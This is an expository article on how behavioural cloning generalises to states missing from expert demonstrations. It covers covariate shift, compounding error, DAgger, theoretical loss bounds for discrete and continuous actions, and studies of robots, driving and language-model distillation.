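# How well imitation learning from expert demonstrations generalises to states outside the training data

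## Behavioural cloning and the states its data leave out

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. The expert may be a person with a joystick, a hand-written controller or another trained program. Engineers use it when showing a task is easier than defining a score for it, and have applied it to cars, helicopters, robot arms and video games. In behavioural cloning, the simplest form, the program learns to predict what the expert did from what the expert saw, then acts on its predictions.

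A good expert rarely gets into trouble, so the demonstrations include few difficult situations. The program will meet some once it takes over. Evidence on how well it copes comes from mathematics, laboratory robots, driving and contests against opponents, and the findings do not always agree.

### States, policies and the loss function

The standard description divides time into steps. At each step the world is in a state s, such as a robot arm's joint angles and the positions of nearby objects. The agent picks an action a, such as a motor command. The next state depends on both s and a, usually with some randomness. A policy π maps states to actions, and π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s under that policy. Today the policy is most often a neural network. An episode is one run of the task, the horizon H is the number of decisions in it, and a trajectory is its sequence of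 states and actions.

Real robots rarely have access to the full state, so their policies work from observations such as camera images. Santana (2025) notes in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that the same algorithms still apply, though missing information may reduce performance.

Behavioural cloning starts from M recorded pairs, each holding a state and the action that the expert took there. Training searches for the network parameters θ that make the average disagreement with the expert as small as possible:

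L(θ) = (1/M) Σⱼ ℓ(aⱼ, f(sⱼ, θ)),  j = 1, …, M

Here f is the network's output and ℓ is the penalty for a single pair. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, a common penalty is the squared error ‖a − f(s, θ)‖². When the expert chooses from a fixed list of actions, the network outputs a probability for each one and the penalty is −ln π(a | s, θ), which is small when the network gives the expert's action a high probability. This is supervised learning, the same method used to train image classifiers. The learner never acts during training, and the expert provides nothing beyond the demonstrations. The expert doesn't have to be good. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) measures the learner by how far its score falls short of the expert's, and allows any expert policy.

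The sum ignores the order of the pairs, which is convenient during training. When the policy acts, though, each action helps determine the next input. This breaks the usual statistical assumption that examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) starts from this problem.

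### ALVINN and the edge of the road

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a steering system that Dean Pomerleau developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s to drive the Navlab, a modified Chevrolet van. The first version, described in *ALVINN*, learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images labelled with the correct steering direction, not from a human driver. The van then followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Pomerleau was already considering training the network on real driving, but he recognised that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network would also have to learn how to return to the road centre after a mistake.

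Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes training a network on live camera images while a person drives a van at about four miles per hour. The network learns to match the person's current steering direction. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the camera never records the view from near the verge. The network will sometimes stray there when it drives by itself, but no training example shows how to steer back.

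Pomerleau used software to create the missing views. It shifted each camera image sideways in steps of 0.25 metres, seven to the left and seven to the right, moving the near part of the road further than the distant part to keep the perspective correct. This produced 14 extra images, the outermost showing the road from 1.75 metres off the driver's line. The driver had supplied no steering direction for these positions, so the software had to calculate one. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a variant that also rotated the images by up to six degrees. In this variant, the new target was the direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver was already steering towards, a fixed distance ahead. After about five minutes of this training, the network could steer the van at up to 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of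 road it had never encountered.

The trick depended on Pomerleau knowing beforehand which states the recordings lacked and being able to work out the right action in them with simple geometry. Neither condition holds for a robot that has knocked over a cup. In DAgger, a later method, the expert instead provides the extra labels by specifying what to do in states that the learner has reached.

### Why a low prediction error is not enough

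The usual test of a supervised learner measures its error on held-out examples. For a policy, this is an open-loop test. The policy predicts an action for each recorded state, but the next state comes from the recording regardless of the prediction. In closed loop, each action affects the next observation.

Held-out error measures how well the policy predicts the expert's actions in states the expert reached, but success depends on how the policy acts in the states it reaches itself. This difference in the distribution of states is called covariate shift. Compounding error is the growth of that shift over an episode. A small mistake takes the policy to a slightly unfamiliar state, where it is more likely to make another mistake that takes it somewhere even less familiar.

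*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car whose policy takes its own previous action as an input. In the recordings, a driver who is braking at one instant was nearly always braking the instant before, so a policy that repeats the last action predicts very accurately and has low held-out error. On the road, when the car brakes once by mistake, its next input shows that it has just braked, so it keeps braking. Testing on more held-out recordings of the same drivers would hardly expose the fault, because repeating the last action gives the right answer in nearly all of them.

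Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, tested whether error on held-out demonstrations predicts success on a low-cost robot arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four types of policy on between 12 and 200 demonstrations, scored 82 of the resulting networks on 25 held-out demonstrations, and compared the scores with 930 attempts on the arm. Within each type, lower held-out error went with more success, but no more strongly than the number of demonstrations alone would predict. Across types, lower error went with less success. A diffusion policy, a network that generates actions by removing noise in stages, had the lowest held-out error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts.

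The arm never left its rest position in 96% of its attempts. No held-out demonstration could contain this failure, because the demonstrator always moved. Training slightly rewarded staying still, because each demonstration began with a short idle stretch in which the correct prediction was not to move. When Cowling cut these stretches from the training data, the matched diffusion policies succeeded in 34 of 70 attempts, up from 2 of 40.

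This is a case study of one task on one arm, and part of the upside-down ranking is an artefact of the scoring. The policies predict several future actions at once (action chunking), and errors grow with distance into the future, but Cowling scored the diffusion policy over 24 steps and another type over 100. SmolVLA and π0.5, both vision-language-action models (robot policies built on a pretrained model of images and text), avoid this problem because both were scored over 50 steps. After 200 demonstrations, their errors were nearly equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but their success rates were 38% and 73%. Among attempts in which the arm started to move, the rates were 71% and 73%, so almost the whole difference came from the arm failing to start under SmolVLA, a failure the held-out data did not cover.

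Simulated driving gives similar results with many more networks. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) compared 82 driving models and found that two error measures, which earlier researchers had designed to track closed-loop success, had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with the overall driving score. They attribute this partly to compounding error and partly to recorded driving being mostly uneventful, so that an average over it hides what happens in emergencies. They also point out that errors of equal size can have very different consequences. For example, a wrong merge to the left may be harmless, while the same error to the right hits a car.

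Better open-loop metrics can narrow the gap. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), the product of three scores, for avoiding collisions, keeping to the drivable area and making progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop results, though across only eight methods. Aich and colleagues tested a related composite score in their own simulator and found that it predicted closed-loop results less well than an error measure weighted by the model's uncertainty, which had a correlation of 0.69. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats these scores as proxy evidence because some rankings still reverse in closed loop.

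### Three ways of leaving the data

Compounding error is only one way a policy can reach an unfamiliar state. When errors compound, the environment is the same as it was during recording, and the expert would still do well in it. The policy's own departures from the expert cause the shift, and a closer copy would reduce it. Experimenters study this by running the policy under the recording conditions and measuring how its losses grow with the horizon. Mathematical proof is also useful here, because the learner and the expert face the same dynamics.

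A separate problem arises when the objects, place, lighting or dynamics differ from those in the recordings. Even the first observation may then be unfamiliar, before the policy has made any mistake. An early example is ALVINN, a network that Pomerleau trained on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side on the way back, because it had learned to steer mainly by the ditch, which was now on the left. Cowling's arm had a milder version of this problem because the test room was dimmer than the room in the recordings. The original diffusion policies started moving in 2 of 50 attempts in dim light and 16 of 50 in brighter light.

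A policy's low error under its training conditions does not show how it will behave under new ones. Useful evidence comes from tests that change known factors, preferably one at a time, and record what the training data contained. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, observe that when the task, the surroundings and the robot's body change together, it is hard to identify what needs to adapt.

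The third route runs through an opponent. In a board game or an air fight the next state depends on the other side's action b as well. If the opponent follows a policy ν, then the dynamics that the learner faces are

P_ν(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b ν(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

Although the rules of the game, P, stay fixed, a new opponent effectively gives the learner a new environment. Unlike bad weather for a self-driving car, an opponent can respond to the learner, and one who has studied its policy can steer it into the states where it plays worst. A good average against the usual opponents is weak evidence of how the policy would do against such a player. A determined search for the best reply to the policy, or a proof that holds for every opponent ν, would be stronger evidence.

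### Coverage, a guaranteed minimum and a ceiling

Coverage is the term for how well the demonstrations represent the states that matter at deployment. It has two senses. Let p(s) be the probability of state s in the demonstrations and q(s) its probability when the learned policy acts. In the first sense, a state is covered if p(s) is above zero. The second sense is about proportion, and its usual measure is the largest ratio between the two,

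C = maxₛ q(s)/p(s),

which theorists call a concentrability coefficient.

The first sense is too weak by itself. Suppose the policy always acts wrongly in one state, which makes up one in 10,000 of the expert's states, and correctly everywhere else. Its error on the expert's states, ε, is 0.0001. If that state makes up one in 100 at deployment, C is at least 100 and the policy errs once in every 100 decisions. In general, the error rate at deployment is at most Cε. If the policy reaches a state that the expert never visits, C is infinite and the bound no longer limits the error rate.

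Pomerleau ran into both kinds of gap. His training data had no views from the edge of the road. The data did include curves, but a long straight stretch near the end of a training run could add so many near-identical images that the network learned always to steer straight ahead. To prevent this, he kept a store of 200 varied images.

When states are continuous, the definitions apply to regions, since no exact camera image ever recurs. Cowling's ball positions give a rough idea of the scale. The typical test position was 25 millimetres from the nearest ball in the training data with 12 demonstrations, and 5 millimetres with 200. Success tended to be lower at the more distant positions, though ten positions are too few to isolate the effect of distance. The diffusion policy trained with the idle stretches still mostly failed to start, even when the training data included balls close to the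 test positions.

When the learned policy plays against an opponent ν, both q and C depend on ν. Demonstrations recorded against cautious players may cover games with such players thoroughly but leave out most of the states an aggressive player would bring about. This raises two separate questions about J(ν), the learned policy's score against ν.

One question is whether we can use the coverage and the error on the demonstrations to calculate a minimum for J(ν) that holds against any opponent. This minimum is closely related to the Nash gap, which measures how much players could gain by switching to their best reply. Coverage alone could not guarantee a minimum, since a policy may act badly in a state that its data contain.

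The other question is whether coverage sets a maximum on how well a policy trained on a given set of demonstrations can score. Foster and colleagues bound how far the learner falls short of the expert, which guarantees a minimum but leaves open the possibility that the learner does better. For example, if an expert knows the right move but slips at random one time in ten, a policy that always picks the expert's most frequent action in each state would leave out the slips. Missing states do not establish a maximum either, because the loss function leaves the action undetermined in a state with no data. What the network does there depends on how it generalises, and ALVINN generalised well enough to keep driving on a new stretch of road.

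## What is proved when actions are discrete

An agent that chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as the buttons on a game controller, either matches the expert at a given step or doesn't. Theorists can therefore count its mistakes and work out how much they worsen its performance. Continuous actions such as steering angles need different mathematics, because the learner is nearly always slightly wrong and its errors can grow exponentially.

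The best-known result, from Ross and Bagnell's *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), is that the loss from behavioural cloning can grow with the square of the horizon H.

### The quadratic bound

Suppose that each step earns between 0 and 1 point and that the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let εₜ be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's in the states that the expert reaches at step t. The error rate ε is the average of εₜ over all H steps, and testing the learner on held-out demonstrations gives an estimate of it.

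The proof follows the learner up to its first mistake. Until then it has acted exactly as the expert would, so it is still meeting the expert's states, and the probability that its first mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ. Its error rate on expert states gives no information about what it does afterwards. The proof therefore assumes the worst: the learner earns nothing from step t to the end, while the expert would have earned a point at each of those H − t + 1 steps. Write J for the expected total score, π* for the expert and π̂ for the learner. Adding up the steps gives

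J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ Σₜ εₜ(H − t + 1) ≤ H Σₜ εₜ = εH²

One factor of H counts the chances to make a mistake, and the other counts the steps that a mistake can ruin.

For example, a learner might err with probability 0.001 at every step, in a task where the first mistake loses it the point for that step and for every later one. It earns the point at step t only if it has made no mistake so far, which has probability 0.999ᵗ, so its expected loss over H steps is H − Σₜ 0.999ᵗ. This is about 4.9 points when H is 100 and 18.8 when H is 200, so doubling the length of the episode nearly quadruples the loss. If each mistake lost only the point for its own step, the expected losses would be about 0.1 and 0.2.

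The bound allows losses of 10 and 40 points at these horizons, and some tasks reach them. A learner could have the same average error rate by going wrong only at the first step, with probability εH. If that error loses every point in the episode, the expected loss is εH × H. At H = 1,000 the bound equals the entire score of 1,000 points, so an error rate of one in a thousand doesn't guarantee a score above zero.

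The loss can grow this way even when mistakes aren't permanent. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. During training it receives the correct previous item, but at test time it receives its own last output. With a training error rate of 0.001, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 wrong items in a sequence of 100 and 17.7 in a sequence of 200. The numbers are the same if one wrong item makes every later item wrong until a second mistake cancels it.

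### DAgger and recoverability

Ross and Bagnell proposed two remedies that let the learner influence which states the expert labels. Forward training learns a separate policy for each time step, starting with the first, so that each policy trains on the states the earlier ones lead to. This is impractical for long episodes, because training can't stop until all H policies are trained. SMILe uses a single policy for every time step, which is a random mixture of all the policies learned so far, including the poor early ones.

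DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, replaced both with a simpler loop:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task. In some versions the expert takes over at random for a share of the steps, and that share shrinks from round to round.
3. The expert labels every state in the new recording with the action it would have taken there.
4. The learner retrains on all the data gathered so far.
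5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The guarantee depends on recoverability. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and let ε now be the learner's error rate on the states it reaches itself. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ uHε

To prove this, we can consider a series of runs in which the learner controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest, with t going from 0 to H. Increasing t by one changes who acts at a single step, in a state that the learner has reached, and the expert controls every step after it. If the two would choose the same action there, nothing changes. Otherwise, the change worsens performance by at most u. There are H such changes, and the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of them on average, so the total loss in performance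 is at most uHε.

If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u stays small however long the episode is, and the loss grows in proportion to H. With u = 1 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.1 points over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200, the same as in the example where a mistake affects only one step. But if one wrong turn can send a car over a cliff, u can be as large as H, and the bound is εH² again. DAgger can't change this, because u depends on the task and the expert.

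DAgger also can't make ε small unless some policy in the learner's class matches the expert's labels across all the states gathered. The number of rounds required by the proof grows roughly in proportion to uH. The guarantee covers the best policy produced during those rounds, which might not be the last.

Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a floating track that the kart could fall off. A person supplied the steering. Training behavioural cloning on more laps of human driving did not reduce its falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and seldom showed how to recover. With DAgger, which added about 1,000 images per round, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds. With SMILe, it still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

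In the second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, a position missing from the demonstrations. DAgger collected data in those positions, and its policy learned to get free, eventually covering about 3,000 units of stages that averaged a little over 4,200.

The benefit was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where a program reads a word letter by letter and uses its previous guess to help identify the next letter. Cloning identified 83.6% of letters correctly and DAgger 85.5%. The previous guess was only a small part of the input, so a wrong guess still left the next input similar to the training data.

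### Cloning with the logarithmic loss

The quadratic bound is stated in terms of the error rate ε, but someone collecting demonstrations needs to know how quickly the learner's shortfall declines as the number of demonstrations, n, increases. Older analyses bounded ε in terms of n, then multiplied that bound by H². Foster, Block and Misra obtained a better result by bounding the probability that the learner departs from the expert at any point in an episode.

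The result has three conditions. Training must use the logarithmic loss, the penalty −ln π(a | s). The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy, an assumption called realizability. The learner must also use the same parameters at every time step.

A simple case shows why H can drop out. Suppose the learner chooses from a list of N deterministic policies, one of which is the expert's. A deterministic policy gives each action a probability of 1 or 0, so its logarithmic loss is zero if it matches every recorded action and infinite otherwise. Training therefore rejects any candidate that makes even one mistake in the demonstrations. If a candidate would depart from the expert in a fraction p or more of episodes, its chance of getting through n demonstrations without a mismatch is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−pn). The chance that any such candidate gets through is at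 most N times that. For this to be no more than a small number δ, it is enough that

p = ln(N/δ)/n

The formula for p doesn't include the length of the episode. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, p is about 0.0018. So with 99% confidence, the learner departs from the expert in at most about one episode in 540, whether an episode has 100 steps or 100,000. A bad policy has more chances to go wrong in a long episode after training, but a long demonstration also has more steps that can show that it differs from the expert.

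A departure can lower the score by at most R, the largest possible total score. The shortfall is therefore at most R ln(N/δ)/n in this simple case, and Foster and colleagues prove the same bound, up to a constant factor, for policies that output probabilities. R equals H when every step is worth up to one point, and 1 when the whole episode earns a single pass or fail. The table gives the bounds without constants or δ. For a stochastic expert, one that chooses partly at random, it gives only the term that dominates when n is large.

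| Analysis of behavioural cloning | Each step worth up to 1 point | 1 point for the whole episode |
|---|---|---|
| Older analysis, deterministic expert | H² ln N / n | H ln N / n |
| Foster and colleagues, deterministic expert | H ln N / n | ln N / n |
| Foster and colleagues, stochastic expert | H √(ln N / n) | √(ln N / n) |

Sharing parameters across steps matters because of the ln N term. A learner with a separate policy for each step, and N candidate policies per step, would have Nᴴ combinations. The logarithm of that is H ln N, which brings back the factor of H that the new analysis removed. An ordinary neural network avoids this extra factor by applying the same weights at every step. Its weights can take infinitely many values, so the theory replaces ln N with other measures of the policy class's complexity.

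Stochastic experts are harder to copy because one mismatch no longer rules out a candidate policy. If the expert goes left 60% of the time, it takes many observations to reject a policy that goes left 50% of the time. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, restate the result using D, the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of the expert's and the learner's trajectories, which ranges from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have no overlap. The shortfall is at most of order R√D + RD in general, and RD for a deterministic expert. With n demonstrations, D falls to about ln(N/δ)/n, so halving the shortfall takes about twice as many demonstrations from a deterministic expert but about four times as many from a stochastic one. People rarely do exactly the same thing every time, so the slower rate probably applies to most human demonstrations.

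Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the class of policies, querying the expert during training can't improve on the linear bound. A task where one episode in n starts in a rare state and stays there shows why. Each wrong action loses one point and the expert could correct it immediately, so u is 1, the easiest case for recovery. But n training episodes have about a 37% chance of missing the rare state, with or without queries. A learner that has never seen the right action there can lose H points in an episode that starts there, so its expected loss is of order H/n.

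To test the theory, they cloned neural-network experts on three tasks: Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot; BeamRider, an Atari shooting game; and a simple language-generation task that requires writing correctly matched brackets. They varied the episode length (the horizon) and the number of demonstrations. Losses did not grow as fast with episode length as the quadratic bound allows. Walker2d takes continuous motor commands, but a policy that outputs a probability distribution over them can still be trained with the logarithmic loss.

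The theory fits language generation, where the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the state changes only by adding that token to the text. Language models normally learn by next-token prediction, which uses the logarithmic loss and amounts to behavioural cloning of whoever wrote the training text. A maths problem marked right or wrong at the end has R = 1, so the bound for a deterministic expert does not explicitly depend on length.

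In these experiments, the clone had the same architecture as the expert, so a perfect copy was possible in principle. The results are good evidence that losses need not grow quadratically when the assumptions hold, but they don't show what happens when the clone can't represent the expert.

The theorem guarantees that the learner will seldom leave the expert's distribution of states, but not that it will act well once outside. The proof assumes nothing about what the learner does after departing from the expert, and allows it to score nothing from then on. In the example with 10,000 demonstrations, the learner could score zero in one episode out of 540 and still satisfy the bound. Because p refers to episodes like those in the demonstrations, a change in the starting positions, the dynamics or the opponent can make departures much more common.

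### Learners that cannot represent the expert

Behavioural cloning should in theory have improved with more laps of Super Tux Kart, but it didn't. The likely reason is that the learner computed the steering as a weighted sum of the pixel colours in a 25 × 19 image, which is probably too simple to reproduce a person's driving. The mismatch between expert and learner is clearer in Super Mario Bros., because the expert planned with full access to the game's internal state, while the learner saw only a grid of cells around the character and a short history. The expert could therefore choose different actions in two situations that looked the same to the learner.

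Theorists call this misspecification. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* that it is common in robotics, because a robot's sensors and body differ from those of the person it imitates. It is also common in distillation, where a small language model (the student) learns to reproduce the output of a larger one (the teacher).

To allow for misspecification, theorists write the guarantee in two parts:

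D(π̂) ≤ C_app · D_min + C_est · ln(N/δ)/n

D_min is the distance between the expert and the best policy in the learner's class. More demonstrations reduce the last term but leave the first unchanged, so with plenty of data the approximation factor C_app determines how well the learner does. Under realizability, D_min is zero, so C_app doesn't matter.

Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, found that C_app for next-token prediction must be at least of order H in the worst case, when D is the squared Hellinger distance. Suppose the best student is 0.001 away from the expert over whole trajectories. Ignoring constants, next-token prediction might still produce a student 0.1 away when H is 100, and at H = 1,000 the bound would guarantee nothing. So the dependence on horizon that Foster and colleagues removed can return when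 no student can match the expert, and extra demonstrations won't remove it.

Other algorithms can achieve a constant C_app, but they take an impractical amount of computation. Rohatgi and colleagues conclude that there is little hope of an efficient method that does much better than order H in the worst case. But they are cautious about applying this to real language models, and question whether their measure of misspecification is meaningful for pre-training.

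The result also depends on the choice of distance. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) report in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* that Xu and colleagues (2026) proved a constant C_app for the same training loss when the distance is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is the average, over the expert's trajectories, of the logarithm of the expert's probability divided by the learner's. It is never smaller than the squared Hellinger distance, and it is infinite if the learner gives zero probability to anything the expert might do. The better factor therefore multiplies a divergence that can be much larger than the squared Hellinger distance, and the data needed to achieve that factor grows with a bound on the probability ratios.

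Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether querying the expert during training could overcome the barrier. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) shows that interaction can help in a different way, by letting the learner represent only the expert's value function Q(s, a), the expected score from taking action a in state s and then letting the expert continue. A value function can be much simpler than a policy. For example, an expert might pass a table sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, in a pattern that is hard to predict. A policy that copies the expert has to reproduce the pattern, but if both routes are equally good, the value function does not have to include it.

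Their method starts from an exact version of the sum in DAgger's proof:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = Σₜ E[Q(s, a*) − Q(s, â)]

Here a* is the expert's action, â is the learner's, and E is the average over the states the learner reaches at step t. Choosing a different action from the expert's loses nothing if the two actions have the same value. Q is unknown, so the algorithm, OVI, searches for actions that would lose little value under every value function in the learner's class. Like forward training, OVI works through the episode one step at a time, so the states the learner will reach at step t are already fixed when OVI chooses how to act in them.

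The bound on the number of expert queries OVI needs depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions, not policies. It also grows with the fifth power of the horizon and the inverse fourth power of the permitted shortfall. Doubling the horizon would multiply the bound by 32, even with the maximum score held fixed, and halving the permitted shortfall would multiply it by 16. The bound shows that learning from values is feasible in principle, but it isn't a useful estimate of how many queries an engineer would need.

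Viano and colleagues also prove that interaction is necessary when the only assumption is that the learner can represent the expert's value function. Any offline method then needs an amount of data that grows with the number of states or with the complexity of the expert's policy class. Some offline methods that learn values fail even with unlimited demonstrations, because a policy that matches the expert's values may visit different states from the expert, and the demonstrations can't be used to correct its mistakes there.

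In experiments on standard control tasks, the expert was a network 64 units wide and the learners' networks were at most that wide. Offline methods received 10 demonstrations, and interactive methods had 10 rounds of expert queries. OVI scored higher than behavioural cloning, DAgger and an offline method that learned values. Its advantage was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. Because DAgger also queried the expert, interaction alone can't explain that advantage.

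Liu and colleagues show that interaction can even mislead training. They construct a two-step task with two candidate students. The good student nearly matches the teacher in the states it usually visits, but makes a large error in one state that it rarely reaches. The bad student reaches that state often. If training begins with the bad student, its trajectories contain many examples on which the good student scores worse. Retraining on those examples, as DAgger does, selects the bad student again, and further rounds don't correct the choice.

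One solution is to give less weight to states that a candidate policy would rarely reach itself. With this correction, and access to the teacher's probability for every possible action, training on the student's trajectories has the same guarantee, up to constants, as training on the teacher's. If the student has access only to the teacher's probability for the action it took, online training can need substantially more data, since the student may not try the actions to which the teacher gives high probability. These results concern the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the student's trajectories instead of the teacher's, and the constants in the results can themselves grow with H.

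### Experts that make random errors

Engineers often improve a language model by on-policy distillation, a close relative of DAgger. The student writes an answer, and the teacher provides next-token probabilities at each point in it. This frequently works better than cloning the teacher's answers, even when the student and teacher have the same architecture. Misspecification can't easily explain the difference in that case.

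Sriraman and colleagues propose that the teacher is a noisy version of the expert worth imitating. In their model, the demonstrations come from

π_η(a | s) = (1 − η) π*(a | s) + η ν(a | s)

The teacher acts as the clean expert π* would with probability 1 − η, and draws an action from the noise distribution ν with probability η. The learner has to match the score of π*. Foster and colleagues' theorem still applies to copying the noisy teacher, but a faithful copy would reproduce the teacher's errors.

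In the worst case, removing the errors using recordings alone requires (1 − η)^−(H+2) times as many demonstrations as would be needed from an expert that never slips, where η is the probability of a slip at each decision and H is the number of steps in an episode. For episodes of 100 steps, this factor is about 46,000 if the expert slips once in ten decisions, but only about 2.8 if it slips once in a hundred. The factor therefore becomes very large when there are several slips per episode.

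The difficulty comes from poor coverage. If the expert slips on one step in ten, the chance of completing 100 steps without a slip is about one in 38,000. If each slip leads permanently to different states, the demonstrations hardly ever show the later states that a learner without slips would reach, and the concentrability coefficient is about 38,000.

Interaction avoids this because the learner chooses the actions. It can reach the later states without adding noise of its own and query the expert there. The expert still answers wrongly some of the time, but repeated answers reveal which action it favours. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of rounds then grows only with H² and with 1/(1 − η)². The second factor is about 1.2 for the expert that errs in one decision out of ten (η = 0.1).

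That result assumes that the learner knows both the noise rate and the noise distribution. When it knows neither, there is a guarantee that doesn't depend on the horizon, provided the clean expert is deterministic and the noise isn't too frequent or too concentrated on particular actions. Some such condition is unavoidable, because if the noise made one wrong action more common than the right one, repeated queries would only make the learner more confident in the mistake.

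They tested a version of on-policy distillation based on the theory by training models to add 31 numbers modulo 7 (keeping only the remainder after division by 7) and to solve school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. On the addition task, the teacher's output was either clean or corrupted with probability 0.2. On GSM8K, the teacher ran at a temperature of 1 or 4; a higher temperature makes its choice of tokens more random. With little noise, the new method performed about as well as offline cloning and standard on-policy distillation. With heavy noise, it did much better than both. The results fit the theory, though a temperature of 4 makes a teacher far more erratic than in normal use.

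## What is proved when actions are continuous

A steering angle can take any value in a range. If an expert turns the wheel by 3.2 degrees and a learner turns it by 3.2004, the car follows nearly the same path. In the proofs for discrete actions, this difference would still count as a mistake, and two real numbers calculated separately almost never match exactly.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, consider a learner that receives n exact samples of an unknown function on the interval from 0 to 1, whose slope never exceeds 1. The learner can estimate the function to within about 1/n, but the probability that its estimate is exactly right at a new point can remain zero however large n is. The guarantee of Foster and colleagues has the same problem because it depends on the squared Hellinger distance D. If a deterministic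 learner's first action always differs from a deterministic expert's, even by a tiny amount, D equals 1, its maximum, and the bound does not rule out a score of zero.

An alternative is to measure the size of each error. Suppose that changing one action by a small amount z changes the total later cost by at most Lz, with the learner in control afterwards. The learner's shortfall is then at most L times the sum of its action errors on the expert's states. The bound is useful if L is moderate, but L can grow exponentially with the horizon.

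### Stability with and without the policy

Control theorists describe what happens to small errors in terms of stability. Imagine two copies of a system that start in slightly different states, x₁ and x₁′, and receive slightly different actions, uₖ and uₖ′. The system is exponentially incrementally stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that

‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ₊₁′‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x₁ − x₁′‖ + Σₖ Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ‖uₖ − uₖ′‖

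Because ρ is below 1, each past difference matters less with every step. A system is open-loop stable if this holds when the actions are a fixed sequence. It is closed-loop stable under a policy if this holds when the policy chooses the actions and u is a disturbance added to them. A broom balanced on a hand is open-loop unstable, but closed-loop stable under a skilled balancer.

A system can have both properties and still become unstable when the learner takes over. For example, in the one-dimensional system x′ = 0.9x + u, where x′ is the next state, the expert always plays u = 0, so any deviation from zero shrinks by 10% per step. The learner plays u = 0.15x, which is wrong by only 0.0015 at x = 0.01 and by even less closer to zero. But this makes the next state 1.05x, so a deviation of 0.01 grows to about 1.3 in 100 steps, whereas under the expert it would shrink to less than 0.000001.

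The fault in this illustration would be easy to correct, because a demonstration starting at x = 1 would show that the expert still plays 0 there, while the learner plays 0.15. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a harder problem, in which the demonstrations can't reveal the right response to a deviation.

### Two systems that the demonstrations cannot tell apart

At the core of their construction are two systems, each with its own expert. The learner doesn't know which of the two it is in. The state has two coordinates, x and y, and the action has two parts, u and v. With one choice of the construction's parameter, the systems are

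System A: x′ = 1.5x + 0.75y + u,  y′ = −0.75x + v

System B: x′ = −0.875x + 0.75y + u,  y′ = v

Both systems are open-loop stable. In system A, a growing x makes y negative, which then reduces x. Each system is also closed-loop stable under its own expert, which brings the state to zero in one step. The experts respond to x in opposite directions, with u = −1.5x − 0.75y in A and u = 0.875x − 0.75y in B. But the demonstrations that start near zero all have x = 0, where both experts apply u = −0.75y and v = 0, so these demonstrations are identical in the two systems.

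If the learner copies the expert's response to y and guesses a response of ax to x, the 0.75y terms cancel, which also removes the effect that kept system A stable. Each step then multiplies x by 1.5 + a in system A and by −0.875 + a in system B. A deviation shrinks only if its factor lies between −1 and 1. The two factors differ by 2.375, which is more than the width of that range, so for any a the deviation grows in at least one system, by a factor of at least 1.18 per step. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would poorly imitate an expert whose action is −0.75y.

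Something also has to push the learner away from x = 0. Half of the episodes start in another region, where returning to zero requires computing a complicated function of the state. The learner's estimate of this function is off by about εₙ = n^(−s/k), where n is the number of demonstrations, k is the number of variables and s measures the function's smoothness. After the first step, the learner is therefore about εₙ from zero, in a direction missing from the demonstrations near zero, and the deviation starts to multiply.

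Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for any method that produces a "simple" policy, there is a problem in this family where the expected loss is at least a constant times

min{1.05ᴴ εₙ, 1/(ML²)}

A policy is simple if its average action varies smoothly with the state, its random noise is the same in every state, and it depends only on the current state. This includes many ordinary neural networks trained with squared error, as well as Gaussian policies with a fixed spread. L limits how steeply the average action can change, and M limits how sharply it can bend. An ordinary learner can keep its error on the expert's own states to order εₙ. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 when H is 100 steps and 17,000 when H is 200.

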